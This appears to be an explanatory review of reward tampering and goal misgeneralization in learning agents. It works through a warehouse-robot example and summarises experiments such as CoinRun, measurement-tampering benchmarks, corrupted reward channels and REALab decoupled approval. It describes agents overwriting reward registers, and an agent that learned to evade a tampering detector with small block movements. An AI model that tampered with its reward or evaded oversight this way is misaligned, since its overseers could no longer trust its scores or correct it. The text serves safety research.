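Many reward heads don't output a plain sum. The table shows what three alternatives predict for an empty shelf with a forced display. The logistic head outputs a probability of reward. Its 50% boundary lies halfway between the two training situations, and it assigns a full shelf a 99% probability of reward. The logarithmic head learns to predict ln(1 + *r*) and converts the result back into a reward.

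| Output | Display at 1, equal scales | Display at 10, equal scales | Display at 1, shelf scaled by 3 | Display at 10, shelf scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sum capped at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic | 0.41 | 31 | 0.07 | 1 |

The cap prevents a forced display from scoring higher than a full shelf, and the logistic output limits the excess to 0.01. With either, a forced display can still score about as much as a full shelf at every step, which is more than the robot gets by working. The logarithm makes the largest prediction worse, because reversing it turns a moderate extrapolation into a huge reward.

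MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 compress rewards in a similar way, but they also spread their predictions over fixed bins. The warehouse data contain only rewards of 0 and 1, so training lowers the probability of every bin that neither reward uses. A display forced to 10 would therefore probably score about 1 at most, and the robot would gain nothing by typing 10 instead of 1. The limit on the value head is looser because its training targets are sums of many rewards.

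### What trained agents learned to value

Trained networks don't always divide credit for reward among the features that accompanied it in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin gave the only reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

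The researchers also measured what the value head had learned, using 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The predictions thus depended almost entirely on the wrong feature. Size may be part of the reason, as in the pixel example, since the wall at the end is much larger than the coin.

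The policy had learned something different from the value head. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The value head rated the position just before the wall highest, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. This kind of disagreement would matter in a planner such as MuZero, where the policy guides which actions the search tries and the heads score the results.

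Other games gave similar results:

- In a maze where the reward was always a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner even after the cheese had moved.
- An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, in 89% of 102 trials (leaving out trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem).
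- In a game that rewarded opening chests, keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chest, though it needed only half.

The agent in the third game occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, a display in the corner of the screen that showed what it already had. This is a small example of an agent treating a display as the thing it represents, although the inventory showed keys, not reward.

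In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. The maze agent needed more varied training and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese appeared over quite a large area.

This remedy is harder to apply to the warehouse. In CoinRun, the game continued to reward the coin wherever it was, so the agent learned from the varied levels to pursue the coin. If the designers force the display to 1 by overwriting the register, the recorded reward is also 1, and training on it would teach the reward head to predict reward from the display. They would have to change that recorded reward to 0 themselves.

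Some methods need fewer corrections of this kind. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several classifiers that all fit the training data but differ on unlabelled examples, then uses a few new labels to choose among them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after further training on levels where the coin had moved, without reward information from those levels. For the robot, either approach would require recordings in which the shelf and the display don't match.

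All of Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agents were model-free. A LessWrong contributor has guessed that an agent trained with Dreamer would behave more like a reward maximiser in the cheese maze, because Dreamer's developers put more effort into building an effective maximiser. The contributor reported no experiment, and the reason seems insufficient. While the cheese is always in the corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward, so being better at maximising reward doesn't favour learning one over the other. Dreamer's decoder wouldn't necessarily help either, since the latent state needn't record the position of something that never moves. The guess could be tested by training Dreamer on these mazes and then moving the cheese.

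The games show that a value head can rate a situation highly when the real source of reward is absent. But the coin and the wall are parts of the game, and no agent could change how the game calculated its score, so the results don't show whether a network would favour a shelf or a register.

### Predictors tested on tampered measurements

Experiments on language models come closer to a reward-channel intervention. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something good has happened. In the simplest, a short program starts with a diamond in a vault, and a "protector" and a "robber" then act on the vault. Three measurements afterward record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

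Some programs make all three measurements positive after the diamond is gone. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but the vault contains a rock just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and print the description. The rock is a false input, like the photograph in the warehouse, while the rewritten functions are interventions on the measuring program. The language model reads the whole program, so it has all the information it needs to detect the tampering, unlike a robot facing a perfect photograph.

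Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always correct, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes aren't. The diamond data contain 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. A tenth of the untrusted examples are fakes, with three positive measurements and no diamond, but the model isn't told which ones. The researchers measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real diamond gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake. Random guessing gives 0.5.

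One baseline trained the model only on trusted examples, much as the robot's reward head learns only from untampered experience. On the diamond data, four other methods beat this baseline, and three of them reached 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. At 0.93, a fake still outscores a real diamond 7% of the time, and a planner that could choose among many fakes would look for the ones that outscore real diamonds.

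The result was worse for a dataset of stories about an AI system with a profit target. In some stories the system made the money, while in others it planned to forge the bank's website and mislead the auditor. GPT-4 supplied the measurements and the correct answers. Roger and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict the measurements on all the stories, including the tampered ones, and trained a probe on its internal state using only trusted stories. The probe's AUROC was significantly below 0.5, so it scored fakes above real successes more often than not. This is the clearest evidence here that a predictor given only untampered labels can score tampering above real success, though the dataset was small, with only about 400 trusted training stories.

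The 0.93 came from probing for evidence of tampering, the best method on most of the datasets. It relies on failed attempts at tampering. If a robber fakes the hardness but not the shine, the measurements disagree, so the example must involve some interference. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these examples from trusted ones, and it often recognised successful tampering as well. The designers could use the same method in the warehouse if it had a scale under the shelf as well as the camera. If a robot overwrote only the camera's result, the two would disagree, and the designers would have an example of tampering that nobody had to label.

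On the diamond data, the methods did about as well on programs built only from kinds of action left out of training. This is encouraging for detecting tampering that training never showed, but the same people wrote all the actions, and the models may have exploited patterns in their writing. Replacing most of the programming words and symbols with random letters hardly affected the results, which suggests that the models didn't rely much on understanding code. On a fourth dataset, about whether programs were correct, no method clearly improved on the baselines. The researchers used fixed examples, so nothing in the experiment searched for tampering that would escape detection.

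### Eliciting what a model knows

*Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection* describes detecting tampering as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, a broader problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. A model may have worked out that the diamond is gone, and the difficulty is training it to report this when the people asking can't check.

Suppose the designers add a network to the robot that answers "Is the shelf full?" from the world model's latent state, and train it on answers that people have checked. It could learn to be what *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents about the shelf. It could also learn to be a "human simulator", which predicts what a person with limited evidence would conclude. The two give the same answers as long as the people are right. Similarly, a reward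 head could learn to predict reward from the shelf or from the register.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this problem using the same causal influence diagrams as Everitt and colleagues. They proved that no training strategy that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent that simulates the evaluator behaves just as well in training as an honest one, so the feedback can't favour either.

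The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. In the regression example, the corresponding fact is that any weights that add up to 1 fit the data, which doesn't determine whether training ends at 1/2 or somewhere else. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use an agent's internal state, such as the probes for tampering. The result from Friedl and colleagues is therefore a reason to develop such methods, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work.

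*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a different approach for language models. During training, the model learns from evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. In deployment, the designers ask it to act as if the evaluator were ideal. A reward head could similarly learn from cameras of varying reliability and then predict the score a perfect camera would give. But if training never included a perfect camera, this prediction is also an extrapolation.

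### Treating reward as evidence about the training setting

A planner can avoid depending on a single extrapolation if it considers every reward function that would have worked in training. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that designers write down as evidence of what they want, valid for the environment they had in mind. If the designers wrote the weights w̃ for the training environment M̃, the probability that their true weights are *w* is

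P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot collects, on average, when it follows w̃ in training, and β measures how good the designers are at writing reward functions. Z(w) sums the exponential over all the reward functions they could have written. So a candidate *w* is plausible if the robot's behaviour in training would have been good, judged by *w*.

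In the warehouse, the shelf and the display always match during training, so any two weights with the same sum lead to the same behaviour there. Apart from the prior P(w), they are all equally plausible. The agent then chooses the plan that does best under the worst plausible weights:

best plan = argmax over plans ξ of [ min over plausible w of wᵀφ(ξ) ]

where φ(ξ) lists the features that the plan ξ would collect. If the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, a full shelf with a 1 on the display scores 1 under all of them. A forced display scores 0 in the worst case, where all the credit belongs to the shelf, and typing 10 instead of 1 doesn't help.

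Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a small grid world with grass, dirt and a target. The designers never considered lava, which made up 5% of the test maps. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched throughout training but differed on lava. One sensor gave the same reading for lava as for the target, and the other gave the same reading as for grass. A robot that took the written reward literally could walk into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors identified as the target.

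Another version is closer to a learned reward head. The researchers fitted a linear reward predictor to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, each described by 50 numbers, and then introduced lava. The predictor's score for lava was arbitrary, but the cautious robot mostly avoided it. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. This classifier can't score lava higher than the target, but with several lava squares on the map, it had a fair chance of mistaking at least one for the target. The capped reward head has the same weakness, because its errors can't exceed the best honest score but can equal it.

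The method has drawbacks. Like other pessimistic planners, the robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The calculation requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, and the tests used only linear reward functions. The method works only if the true reward function is among the candidates. If the robot's features include the display but not the shelf, no choice of weights would express what the designers want.

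### Whether unfamiliar states score near average or high

One view is that a reward head gives unfamiliar states roughly the average reward from its training. If a strange picture activates few of the features that the head has learned to use, the output stays close to a default value, which is often near the average. For the robot, that would be 0.3, which is also the average reward per step for honest work. With γ = 0.99, a tampered state that scored 0.3 forever would be worth 29.1 after three unrewarded steps to reach it, compared with 30 for honest work, so a slightly higher prediction would make tampering worth more.

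The opposite view is that unfamiliar states can score very high, as the display forced to 10 does when the reward head is a plain sum. This is more likely to matter when the agent uses a search, because the search has to find only one state that the heads overrate.

The experiments don't support either view as a general rule. In CoinRun, the end of a level without its coin was unfamiliar, but the value head scored it about as highly as the end with the coin, and far above other parts of the level. The score seems to depend mainly on which familiar features a state keeps. A bare shelf with a gripper on the keyboard mostly resembles the unrewarded situations in the robot's data, so a low score is more likely than a high one. A visible display adds a feature that always accompanied reward, and the score then depends on how much of the reward the predictor attributed to the display. Scores far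 above those for honest work are most plausible when the robot can push such a feature beyond its training range and the predictor's output has no upper limit.

If a robot can't see its register, its reward head would therefore most likely predict a reward close to 0 for a first overwrite, so the robot would have little reason to try one. But this prediction would be wrong about the reward the robot would actually receive, and a robot that was still learning could discover the error by accident.

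## Experiments with agents that can tamper while they learn

Suppose the robot bumps the keyboard while carrying a box past the computer, and this puts a 1 in the register even though the shelf is empty. If the robot is still learning, this one accident can set off the following sequence.

1. The robot receives a reward of 1. It saves the step (what it saw, what it did and the reward) in its replay buffer, a store of past experience that supplies the training data.
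2. Training draws the step from the buffer again and again. The reward head's prediction for a gripper on the keyboard rises from near 0 towards 1, and the world model learns which movement led there.
3. Imagined rollouts that begin near the computer can now reach a state with a high predicted reward. Dreamer's actor learns to prefer the movements that lead to it, while MuZero's search can find them before the robot acts.
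4. The robot goes back to the keyboard and types a 1 again. Each success adds another example, so the prediction becomes firmer.

How fast the heads learn depends on the replay ratio, the number of stored steps that an agent trains on for each new step it collects. Hafner and colleagues set this ratio to 32 for DreamerV3's main Atari experiments. An agent that samples a full buffer at random trains on each step 32 times on average before newer experience replaces it, whatever the buffer's size. It trains more often on an early accident, because the buffer holds fewer other steps at that point. If the buffer discards nothing, the agent would train on an accident from step 10,000 about 22 times by step 20,000, and 147 times by step 1,000,000.

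If each replay of the accident closes 5% of the gap between the reward head's prediction and the recorded reward of 1, the head predicts just over 0.30 after seven replays, slightly more than the robot averages by doing its task. After 32 replays it predicts 0.81. The actor can also practice the accident in imagination, because DreamerV3 starts its 15-step imagined rollouts from the steps it replays. If training replays each of the 15 steps before the accident 32 times, 480 rollouts begin close enough to reach the keyboard. An actor that repeated the accident in 1% of these imagined rollouts would do so about five times.

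These figures are idealised. A network uses the same weights for many situations, so the many ordinary bare shelves the robot sees would lower the prediction again. DreamerV3's reward head also often misses a lone reward altogether.

A learner without a world model can't rehearse in this way. A2C, a standard model-free algorithm, updates its policy on fresh experience and then discards it, so it has to repeat an act to learn more from it. If it types a 1 by chance once in 10,000 steps, and each success doubles the chance, tampering becomes routine after about 20,000 steps. But some model-free learners also replay old experience. One of them, Rainbow, learned from 64 stored steps after every two new ones in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), again a ratio of 32. Rainbow could therefore learn from an accident about as often as DreamerV3, but without a world model it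 couldn't imagine other ways of getting to the keyboard.

### Faulty tiles and a bucket

Researchers have tested parts of this sequence in small grids. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tested agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile gave an observed reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Depending on the setup, one, two or four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. The agents used Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and took a random action 10% of the time. The table gives average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

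| Agent | Observed, one good tile | True, one good tile | Observed, four good tiles | True, four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Quantilising agent | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |

Q-learning settled on the faulty tile, which gave only 0.1 more reward per step than a good tile. Adding more good tiles did not change this, because none of them gave more reward than the faulty tile.

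The quantilising agent goes to a tile picked at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold of 0.2. Its true reward varied greatly between runs because it could still pick the faulty tile. A planner could similarly pick at random among its high-scoring plans. If 20 plans passed the threshold and one of them involved tampering, the planner would tamper 5% of the time. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that this fails when many policies get their reward from the same corrupt state. If the search found 200 ways of reaching the keyboard alongside the 19 other plans, the planner would usually tamper.

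They also prove that no learning method avoids the problem without assumptions about the corruption. For every world in which the shelf's reward is real and the typed-in reward is false, there is another with identical observations in which the typed-in reward is real and the shelf's is false. An agent that does well in one does badly in the other, so any agent's worst-case regret (how much less true reward it gets than the best policy) is at least half that of the worst agent. Treating reward as evidence about the true objective doesn't solve this unless the agent can check the evidence from a state that isn't corrupt.

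*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a task that resembles the photograph. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps on the tile that holds a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, and every plant then looks watered. Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow for a million steps on this and seven other kinds of task. Both agents learned to get the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted.

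Neither result is surprising. The grids have at most 100 tiles, and Rainbow began by moving entirely at random, so it could hardly miss the bucket. Leike and colleagues also ask how the agent could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters everything at once. Two newer papers reuse the grids for agents built on language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the bucket. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a task in which a flask of whisky makes most of the agent's later actions random. The agent is told only that the flask is an item worth 5 points, so it has to learn of the danger by experience.

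### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In those grids, the designers wrote the false reward into the rules. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a three-dimensional simulation in which tampering follows from ordinary physics. The agent collects apples, and its reward is the distance between two blocks along one axis. The reward channel is unprotected, because the agent can push, carry or throw either block.

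The simulation represents the reward with two blocks, a base block and an offset block. After each step, it records the correct reward by placing the offset block at the right distance from the base block's original position. If the agent moves the offset block, only the next reading is wrong, because the simulation then puts the block back. Moving the base block makes every later reading wrong by the same amount, so it resembles a lasting change to the warehouse's scoring program, whereas moving the offset block resembles typing a single number into the register.

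In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An agent trained on the block readings ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried to new places. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) counted an episode as tampering if a reading was ever wrong by more than 10. The agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An otherwise similar agent with a protected reward earned 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Since it had nothing to gain from disturbing them, 6% is roughly the rate of accidents.

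The agent's observed returns were about 300 times as large as those of the agent with the protected reward. A gap this large is possible because tampering can produce a reward of any size.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to train agents not to tamper. They trained a network to detect tampering from labelled examples, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward when the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when the network's confidence passed 50%. The detector caught every case of tampering by a separately trained agent. But an agent trained with the detector eventually learned to evade it by turning back and forth between the blocks and moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes and avoided the detector's cut-off in 46% of all episodes. A reward head trained with similar penalties might have the same problem, since it would learn to give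 low scores only to the kinds of tampering that the detector recognises.

### Decoupled approval

Their own remedy changes which action the feedback is about. At each step, the agent picks one action to carry out and, independently, another to ask about. A supervisor rates the second action, and training uses only that rating. The rating reflects the action's long-term consequences, so the agent tries to get the highest rating at each step (its discount γ is 0).

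Suppose the supervisor rates carrying a box 1 and typing at the keyboard 0, but typing adds 10 to whatever rating the computer records. If the feedback is about the action the robot takes, typing gets 10 and carrying gets 1, so the robot learns to type. Under decoupled approval, if the robot types on a share *p* of steps, the recorded ratings average 1 + 10*p* for questions about carrying and 10*p* for questions about typing, so carrying stays ahead by 1 however often the robot types.

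The difference remains because typing inflates every rating equally. If the robot could inflate only the ratings of typing, for instance by installing a program that looked for that question, the method would lose its guarantee. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

Independence is also hard to achieve. A robot that types a lot at one stage of training also asks about typing more often at that stage, when the ratings are inflated, so typing appears better than it is over the whole of training. In a two-state test much like the example, decoupled Q-learning with a correction for this favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 out of 100 runs, compared with 15 without the correction.

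In the apple task, the results were as follows.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on block readings of reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over the first row came from approval without decoupling. Those agents threw the blocks around when collecting apples brought them near, but didn't go looking for blocks, because an agent with a γ of 0 gains nothing from a detour. This fits the theory about horizons. Setting γ to 0 also makes the method less useful for MuZero or Dreamer, since the supervisor has to foresee the consequences that the planner would otherwise work out. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network already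 trained on the protected reward.

None of the agents tested in these four papers on grids and blocks planned with a learned world model. The apple agents used R2D2, a Q-learning method with memory, and PPO, a policy-gradient method. The experiments are good evidence that learners will tamper once they have found through exploration that tampering increases their reward. They are only indirect evidence about planners. For a planner to do the same, its reward head would have to learn the corrupted reward, and its world model would have to predict how to get that reward again.

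### Whether the agent has to stumble on it

Reinforcement can strengthen only what an agent has done, so an agent that never tampers is never reinforced for tampering. *REALab* gives some experimental support for this. When Kumar and colleagues placed the blocks too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to learn about tampering, and the researchers had to move the blocks closer to study it.

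Distance can have a large effect. If an overwrite requires three particular actions in a row, and the robot has a one-in-ten chance of picking each, it succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries. If the overwrite requires eight, the robot succeeds once in 100 million tries. Most of the apple agents trained for about that many steps.

A planner can predict the results of actions it has never tried. If the robot has typed numbers into other computers, its world model may predict that typing changes the register too. But the reward head must also give that result a high score, and a low score seems more likely if the robot can't see the register. So the planner can learn to tamper without first doing it by accident only when the reward head already responds to something the robot can imagine changing, such as a visible display of its reward.

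The other reply, that more capable agents stumble on tampering more often, does not depend on such luck. An agent that chooses among high-level actions, such as "open the settings on that computer", may need two choices instead of eight movements. If it has a one in ten chance of making each choice, it succeeds on average once in 100 tries. Kumar and colleagues also point out that the accident rate depends on how closely the task involves the source of feedback. An agent could solve the apple tasks without noticing the blocks, but a personal assistant has to talk to the person who rates it. A warehouse robot that never needs to enter the computer room is at the safer end of this range.

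### Declining the drug

A planner might also avoid tampering because tampering scores poorly under its present values. Suppose the reward head wrongly predicts 0 for typing at the keyboard. The search passes over plans that lead there, so the buffer collects no examples of typing and the prediction is never corrected. People compare this to someone who knows that a drug would feel good and declines it. That person's brain would learn to want the drug only if they took it, and their present aims give them no reason to take it.

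Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who wrote *Reward Function Design*, treats the brain as a model-based reinforcement learner. He accepts that such an agent can know about a source of reward without being drawn to it, because it judges plans with its learned value function. But he doesn't expect this to keep designers safe in general. If they deliver reward by pressing a button, a model-based agent will generally come to want button presses, since every reward it gets without tampering follows a press. Its current values would then already favour taking control of the button. This is the same question as how a reward head divides credit between the shelf and the display.

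The comparison with the drug also overstates the foresight of MuZero and Dreamer. A person may decline partly because they foresee that addiction would change what they want, and may avoid places where people offer the drug. The robot's world model doesn't predict changes to the robot's own weights, so although the robot sees no point in typing, it also sees no danger in walking past the keyboard. If it types a 1 by accident, training will raise the score regardless of what the robot valued before, much as a spiked drink can addict someone who would have refused the drug.

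Some accidents are hard to avoid because training makes agents act partly at random. Suppose a robot spends 1% of its time within reach of the keyboard, moves at random 1% of the time, and types a 1 with one in 100 of its random movements. At one step a minute, it has an accident about every two years. But if 100 robots share a replay buffer, one of them has an accident about every week, and all of them learn from it. So avoidance could protect a single careful robot for years but fail to protect a fleet. Sharing is common in research too. For example, 80 copies of each apple agent collected experience at the same time.

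### Freezing the reward head and training offline

Designers can interrupt this sequence by freezing the reward head before the robot can tamper. Replaying an accidental tampering during training, however often, would then not change the head's predictions. But MuZero and DreamerV3 also train their value heads on recorded rewards, so the accident could still raise the value head's estimate for standing at the keyboard. To prevent this, the designers would have to compute the value targets from predicted rewards only, as Dreamer 4 does.

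They would also have to freeze the encoder, since retraining it could change what the numbers in the latent state mean. The robot then couldn't learn to recognise a new kind of shelf.

The main drawback of freezing the head is that it keeps its mistakes, which an agent can learn to exploit, as happened in the Atari experiment with a frozen reward model. A robot could likewise exploit a frozen head that overrates a photograph. Continued training on the true state of the shelf would correct that error, but training on the register would reinforce it, because the register also reads 1. So freezing makes most sense when designers can't trust the reward signal during deployment, and little sense when they have trustworthy labels to train on.

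Offline training, in which an agent learns only from data that someone has already collected, goes further by keeping the whole agent fixed. Kumar and colleagues note that it can remove or severely limit the opportunities for tampering. But they expect real projects to alternate between collecting data, training and acting, which brings the opportunities back. The 100 robots above would have about four accidents a month, and a monthly round of training would include all of them. The delay gives the staff time to check the data. If a scale under the shelf shows that the shelf was bare when the register read 1, they can delete that step before any network learns from it.

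Offline data can also be corrupted unintentionally. Uesato and colleagues trained agents to copy a demonstrator whose actions they could read only from the movable blocks. Random bumps often shifted the readings for the rest of an episode, so the agents copied the wrong actions. The agents that learned offline earned about a quarter of the return they achieved with protected readings.

### When actions affect which reward the agent learns

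An agent that keeps learning its reward function while it acts might steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child gets more reward by asking the mother. Asking her sets the child's reward function but teaches the child nothing, because the child already knew what she would say.

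They call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with:

Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h) is the same for every policy π

where h is a possible history of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions that the agent considers possible after h. If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, the child's choice of parent makes no difference to this average.

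Even an unriggable process can go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent then receives 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it receives 1 if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that rewards a win for White. But if the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 99% when it tries to lose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99.

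The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If the child is certain that both parents agree, asking either one only reveals the answer. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove that the converse holds, on average, if the agent considers a large enough set of possible environments.

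A reward head that learns from the register is riggable in this sense. If the robot types 1s into the register while the shelves are bare, the head learns to score such states highly, which it wouldn't do if the robot only carried boxes. The agents in the theory model their own learning and exploit it deliberately. MuZero and Dreamer don't plan around their own future training, so they have no comparable incentive, but typing 1s by accident can still push their learning in the same direction.

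Armstrong and colleagues also present a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent uses the reward function it would have learned under some fixed behaviour, such as carrying boxes, however it actually behaves. A reward head frozen after a supervised period of carrying boxes is a crude version of this method. Nothing the robot types later can change what the head has learned, although the robot can still look for situations that the head gets wrong.

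## Observations of agents built on large pretrained models: what they know about their own scoring

The robot in the earlier examples can learn only from its own warehouse, so it has to affect its register to find out about it. Many agents now start with far more knowledge, because their developers train a large network on text, pictures or video from the internet before training it to act. A network trained on text about computer memory, automatic graders and training runs could guess, before receiving any reward, that its reward comes from a register.

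### What pretraining supplies

Cohen expected advanced agents to start from pretrained world models, which would weaken their bias against the proximal hypothesis. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he also argues that developers wouldn't avoid the problem by keeping agents in toy worlds like a chessboard. Today, people have to notice when solving a small artificial problem would be useful in the real world. A very advanced agent could pick out such problems better than people, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one of them.

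Part of Cohen's prediction about pretrained models has come true. Agents built on pretrained language models are now common, and some reason about how they will be scored. But they generally use the pretrained network as a policy, which produces the next action directly, while Cohen had in mind a planner that uses it as a world model.

Pretraining also makes the distal hypothesis, that reward depends on the shelf, easier to describe. Suppose a robot without pretraining needs 10 bits to describe the shelf and 30 to describe the register. If each bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the odds against the register are about a million to one, and the robot never tests it. If pretraining cuts the descriptions to 3 and 6 bits, the odds fall to 8 to 1. The Bayesian robot would run a test at odds of up to 67 to 1, so it would now test the register. These figures are invented, but they show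 how pretraining could make a test worthwhile even though the shelf remains the more likely explanation.

The text used to train a network probably also includes statements that designers regard overwriting a reward register as cheating. Whether this lowers the score of a tampering plan depends on how the planner scores plans.

### How pretrained planners score an imagined future

The survey *World Models* notes that researchers use the term "world model" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it is a network that predicts the next state, together with a reward predictor. In the broad sense, it is a general-purpose simulator. The survey's examples of large pretrained simulators are Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments; Meta's V-JEPA 2, which is for robot planning; and NVIDIA's Cosmos, which is for machines that act in the physical world. This kind of simulator predicts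 what will happen but not how good the outcome would be, so anyone who wants to plan with it must add a way to score outcomes. Dreamer 4 does this with a reward head trained on labelled recordings.

Planners can also do without a reward head by measuring how close an imagined future comes to a goal. Shen and colleagues cite DINO-WM and JEPA-WMs, two projects built on pretrained vision models, as successes of this approach. If the goal is a picture, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

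cost = ‖ẑ_H − e(o_goal)‖

where ẑ_H is the last latent state of the imagined rollout and e(o_goal) is the encoder's latent state for the goal picture. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested worked in much the same way.

If the warehouse robot plans this way and its goal is a picture of a full shelf, overwriting the register leaves the shelf bare, so the cost doesn't fall and the robot has no reason to do it. But the predicted cost falls almost to zero if the robot holds a photograph of a full shelf in front of the camera. Pretraining on video could make this worse, because videos often show one object blocking the view of another, so the model may predict the photograph's effect well. The model may have learned little about the register, since videos rarely show what is in a computer's memory, but the planner can choose the photograph without that knowledge.

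*World Models* argues that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world and a persistent representation of its state. But scoring programs are text, and so are the manuals and research papers that describe them. A language model could therefore predict what an edit to a scoring program would do even if it couldn't predict how a box would fall.

Shen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the progress of agents that act through text:

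- **A trained reward head.** They added an output layer to a language model and trained it to rank states by reward. The successful examples came from expert play, with a reward that rose steadily to 1, and the failures came from random play, with a reward of 0. A deliberate overwrite resembles neither. The language model may know what an overwrite is, but its reward head has never had to score one.
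- **A language model as judge.** They gave an ordinary language model the goal and a record of events, and asked it to rate progress from 0 to 1. This needs no reward head and no further training. A judge might recognise an overwrite as cheating and give it 0, or might take the 1 in the register as evidence of success. The test data also consisted of expert and random play, so the results don't show which is more likely.
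- **StateFactory.** This is their own method, which compares a list of objects and properties with a description of the goal.

The reward errors suggest that knowledge from pretraining doesn't automatically improve the score. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, had an average error of 0.42 when it answered without reasoning first. The critic from the Vision Language World Model, an existing planner, had an error of 0.74, slightly worse than the 0.71 of uncorrelated predictions. That critic was also built on a pretrained language model, though a much smaller one, and had been trained to score plans in other settings.

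StateFactory's formula makes it possible to work out how the method would treat an overwrite. For each object in the goal, the score is

max over objects in the predicted state of [ similarity of the names × average similarity of the properties ]

Suppose the goal is "shelf: full", and the state after an overwrite is "shelf: empty; register: 1". If the similarity of "empty" to "full" is 0.3, the shelf scores 0.3. The register scores less because its name hardly resembles "shelf", so the overwrite doesn't raise the score. If the designers had described the goal as "register: 1", the same state would score 1. With this method, the planner's knowledge of registers does no harm unless the goal mentions one. However, StateFactory revises its interpretation of the goal after each observation, so a misleading observation could in principle change the goal as well as the state.

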